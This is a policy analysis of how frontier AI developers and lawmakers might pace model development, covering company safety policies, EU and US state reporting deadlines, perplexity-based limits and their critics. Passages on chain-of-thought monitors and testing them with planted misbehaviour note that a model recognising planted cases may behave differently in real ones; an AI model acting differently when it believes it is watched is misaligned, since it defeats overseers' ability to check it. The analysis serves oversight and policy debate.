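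Anthropic included a similar exception before OpenAI did. Its October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind similarly warned that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

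In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy allows for a delay if the company has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the danger significant, but doesn't require one without such a lead. Earlier versions required a pause by default, with a possible exception for competition.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A company that fell behind would also lose some of its ability to study the most capable models and influence policy. Anthropic added that no company might be able to meet the strictest security standards without government help, so the old pledge could have required a pause with no clear end.

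That argument is stronger against a long pause by one company than against a delay of a few weeks, as Anthropic showed when it postponed pretraining in November though no rule required it to. The exception also applies when a commitment is most needed. When several companies are close together, none has the lead that would oblige it to wait, and each can cite the others as a reason to continue. Chris Painter of METR worried at the time that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never force a decision at any one moment.

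### What the law requires, and when

The earliest legal deadline is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this criterion or the developer learns that it will.

Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two-week deadline can pass before there is a model to test. If a developer decides on 1 March to carry out a run that will clearly exceed the criterion, its notice is due by 15 March, even if training starts in May. The Commission learns from the notice that a run is coming, but learns little about its danger, because frontier models now routinely exceed 10²⁵ operations.

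The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed deadlines. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory defines risk tiers, or levels of dangerous capability, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions.

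The code gives a developer a reason to write down when it expects to cross a tier, a forecast its safety team also needs to compare warning time with lead time. But the code sets no date for starting work on the safeguards. A company could correctly predict that it will cross a tier in five months, yet wait until the third month to start a classifier that takes four months to build, and so finish it too late.

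A signatory to the code must also give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, it can take up to 15 more working days to deliver the full report. Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three months after the public preview. If the code had applied and the preview had counted as market entry, Google would have had about three weeks to deliver it.

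The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better testing method could provide that reason. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before it offers the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the old one within a month.

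California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they notify it of another reasonable schedule.

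New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in many respects but has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, so developers will have to track several sets of state deadlines.

| Law or code | Duty | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of a model above the compute criterion | Two weeks | Meeting the criterion, or knowing that the model will |
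| EU code of practice | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | Part of the developer's safety framework | Anticipation |
| EU code of practice | Model report | By market entry, with up to 15 working days more for the full version | Release |
| EU code of practice | Update the report | Before a deliberate change goes on sale; at least every six months for the most capable models | A change, new evidence or the calendar |
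| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Release |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another stated schedule | The calendar |
| California SB 53 | Publish a material change to the safety framework | 30 days, besides a yearly review | The change |
| California SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery |
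| New York RAISE Act | Report a safety incident | 72 hours | Learning of the incident |

Only the EU's notice and forecast clearly require a company to look ahead. Duties tied to a model's release set a firm date for paperwork but give the company no extra time to build safety measures, because it can finish the report on launch day. California's incident rule takes effect even later. For example, theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, but the developer would need to strengthen its protections as soon as it discovered the theft.

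California's quarterly summary covers internal use, which duties triggered by a model's release do not. But a developer could start using a model internally the day after sending one summary and not report it until the next one, three months later.

A company can also meet a legal duty without changing how it makes decisions. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a developer may prepare one document for the law and another for real use. The two documents may contain the same practices, but a regulator needs to know which one the staff follow to understand what will delay a launch.

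### Pachocki's common limits

If all the leading developers waited, a delay would cost each of them less. Suppose that 1.5 of the original 2 units of monthly cost come from business lost to rivals. When everyone waits, each month costs 0.5 units, so a delay of 3.5 months costs 1.75 units instead of 7. But each company would gain more by breaking the agreement, since it could take customers from all the others. A common limit therefore needs some way to detect and deter cheating.

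In the 22 November essay with OpenAI's perplexity figures, Pachocki proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. The limits would depend on perplexity and other measurements. For each limit, companies would agree beforehand on a concrete milestone that would allow them to continue, and then set the next one.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to test the next generation of models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses those models. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

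The proposal leaves out most of what a company would need to comply. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI staff responded to critics by saying they weren't yet making a specific proposal.

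Companies can measure perplexity consistently if they agree on the text and correct for their different tokenisers, but a developer could manipulate the score. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a new model scores 0.69, which crosses the limit because lower scores are better. The developer makes the model reserve 2% of its probability at every step for a meaningless symbol. Each correct token then gets 98% of its former probability, which raises the score by 0.02, to 0.71. The developer ignores the symbol in normal use, so the model is as capable as before.

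An inspector with access to the weights would catch that trick, but a company could use subtler ones, such as training without text that resembles the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks this makes perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could deliberately spoil its score on a particular dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

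They agree that limiting pretraining alone isn't enough, because a company could stop at the limit and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those improvements, and he hasn't said what the measurements are.

Stein-Perlman also objects that limiting finished models leaves research free to continue. If effective compute keeps growing 15x a year during a 12-month limit, the first training run after the limit could use 15 times as much as the last run before it, which is more than the nearly 12x safety buffer calculated for tests every six months. Someone who stole the accumulated research could make that jump before the limit ended. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on computing power or, failing that, compulsory delays before deployment.

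A cap on all computing used for AI research would slow experiments as well as large training runs, which answers part of his objection. But it would miss efficiency gains. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus argues that perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Combining the two measures would make either harder to evade.

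The milestone may be harder to measure than the limit. Developers could require a new monitor to miss fewer than 1% of planted attempts at misbehaviour. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 attempts with no misses. But a model that recognises planted cases may behave differently in real ones. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, companies will either stay at the first limit for a long time or exceed it on weak evidence.

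### OpenAI's successive thresholds

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, presented a broader version of the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

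Altman and Brockman also want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. This limit could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Pachocki's limits would end when developers reached their milestones, but this one could remain even if a model were perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

Perplexity can't measure that distance. Buck Shlegeris and others found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do, so by this measure AI passed humans when it could barely hold a conversation. A limit relative to people would need a different test, perhaps of whether experts can still follow and check a model's work. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence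 Control Question* (2026).

Altman and Brockman also did not say who would decide whether safeguards were sufficient, which matters because they accept that applying the standards will require some judgement. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested that developers might limit how much frontier capability grows each year, and that an international authority would eventually need to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It proposed tracking computing power and energy use to make this practical.

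Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the White House accord, signed in September, in which six US technology companies agreed to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, so for now enforcement would depend on companies keeping their word. A company that crossed a limit would face criticism, and rivals might retaliate by no longer complying either.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

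In an essay from the same day, Amodei asks for laws instead. He proposes five principles, which cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development overall.

Under the proposal described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

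An assessment before training would give a developer more warning than any duty in California's law, because it could stop a run before a dangerous model exists. But the assessor would have no model to test and would have to rely on scaling forecasts, results from older models and the quality of the planned safeguards. Any errors in the forecasts would therefore affect the decision. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a run in stages and requiring new tests each time effective compute doubled.

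thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would decide whether an assessment is good enough. He thinks that a company willing to follow only the letter of the law could game any report that a legislator is likely to specify. Evaluators working inside the company could help by comparing the report with what they see. According to thezvi, though, Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given their evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because they want to protect intellectual property.

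Under the speed limit, one of the five proposed limits, a new frontier model couldn't help improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. According to The Straits Times, he thinks AI can't yet build its successors without human involvement and understanding but could soon be able to.

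A 90-day wait would cover almost 13 of the hypothetical classifier's 17 weeks. The agency's power to extend the wait matters more than its exact length, because testers who found something alarming on day 80 would otherwise have ten days to finish investigating it.

An inspector could check computing records to see which models a company had used on which projects. Defining when the wait begins would be difficult. If it began at the end of training, a company could use an unfinished version for research and keep training it. A law could prevent this by applying the wait to every saved version above a given capability. The law would also have to cover indirect help, such as when a new model writes training data for an older one that researchers then use.

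The proposed wait limits how people use a model, but not when the developer can release it. A company could therefore release its model on the first day, and customers at another developer might use it to improve their own models. The law would have to bind those customers as well, or the wait would slow the company that made the model and help its competitors.

The last principle, like OpenAI's thresholds, ties progress to safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the version in Amodei's September essay. Once a model reached a threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. Amodei would let the authorities enforce such a rule, but he hasn't published the thresholds or the evidence developers would need.

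Amodei doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. A developer that waited exactly 60 days could therefore still be liable if it knew it needed 80. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from doing more. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

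The proposals depend on Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House may resist a bill. Until a law passes, only the parts that companies adopt themselves are in force.

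### Developers who don't join

Any common limit gives an advantage to a developer that ignores it. If the leading companies stopped at a limit, an outsider six to 12 months behind would catch up in that time, provided it kept its pace. The leaders would have to reach their safety milestone before then, slow the outsider down or accept that it will overtake them. Developers of downloadable models could catch up sooner, since DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was only three to six months behind the leaders.

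At least Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would need to agree to OpenAI's voluntary limits. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic, now publicly traded, and the developers of downloadable models would accept a shared cap. Competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may also break antitrust law, so Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

A US law would bind every company in the country, which would solve the problem at home but not abroad. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways. He wants it to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and better protect model weights and research secrets. He also wants stronger measures against distillation (training one model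 to imitate another).

If these measures doubled the lead from six months to a year, companies would have twice as long to meet a milestone. The measures wouldn't make a permanent limit possible, and each depends on enforcement that could fail. Better protection of model weights is useful whatever China does, because the theft of a model can immediately erase a lead.

Other proposals would also cover the outsiders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving current applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other. Amodei also warns that governments could secretly break such an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting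 with domestic regulation, which the United States could adopt without waiting for a treaty.

### Critics who want more

Several critics think Amodei's proposals would slow progress too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that nothing in them would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Even with a wait between generations, progress can be rapid if each new generation is much better than the last.

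Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that the dangerous stage is six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would then total at most 84 days, while six 90-day waits would total almost a year and a half. On this assumption, the length Congress chose would matter a great deal, but even the longer wait would only postpone the danger unless companies used the time to make their models safer.

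Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. A pause is easier to verify than a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't require anyone to forecast what a model will do. But the permanent ban needs a definition of superhuman ability. That definition would be as hard to write as OpenAI's limit, which is also relative to people. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

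Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only if they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. In his later essay, Amodei asks for the government to have much stronger powers. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic's commitment by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.

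### Critics who fear entrenchment

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules for developers with "armies of lawyers" would let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei, who writes pages about controlling AI, doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off.

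Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a similar worry, though they start from the opposite position. They think regulators don't know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously with official approval. A weak regulator could therefore fail by both burdening small companies and reassuring the public about large ones.

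Critics questioned Anthropic's motives before November. After the company called for a temporary slowdown in June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that it was warning of disaster while racing ahead, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Gary Marcus called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric before a stock market listing. That criticism fits the November announcements less well, because Anthropic has since postponed a training run and moved staff to security, though it could make these real sacrifices and still prefer laws that suit it.

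The risk that rules will entrench the leading companies depends on how legislators write them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that aren't at the frontier, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have exempted models below a significant capability threshold. These exemptions protect most startups, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it became able to compete with the leaders.

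A limit on capability could help challengers, because they could keep improving while the leaders waited at the limit. The leaders would still have more customers and computing power, and they would have helped to choose the test for when everyone can move on. Giving that choice to a body that the leading developers neither fund nor staff would remove much of their advantage. The licensed private testers that Amodei proposes would need similar protection, since a tester that depends on a few large developers for income has a reason not to delay them.
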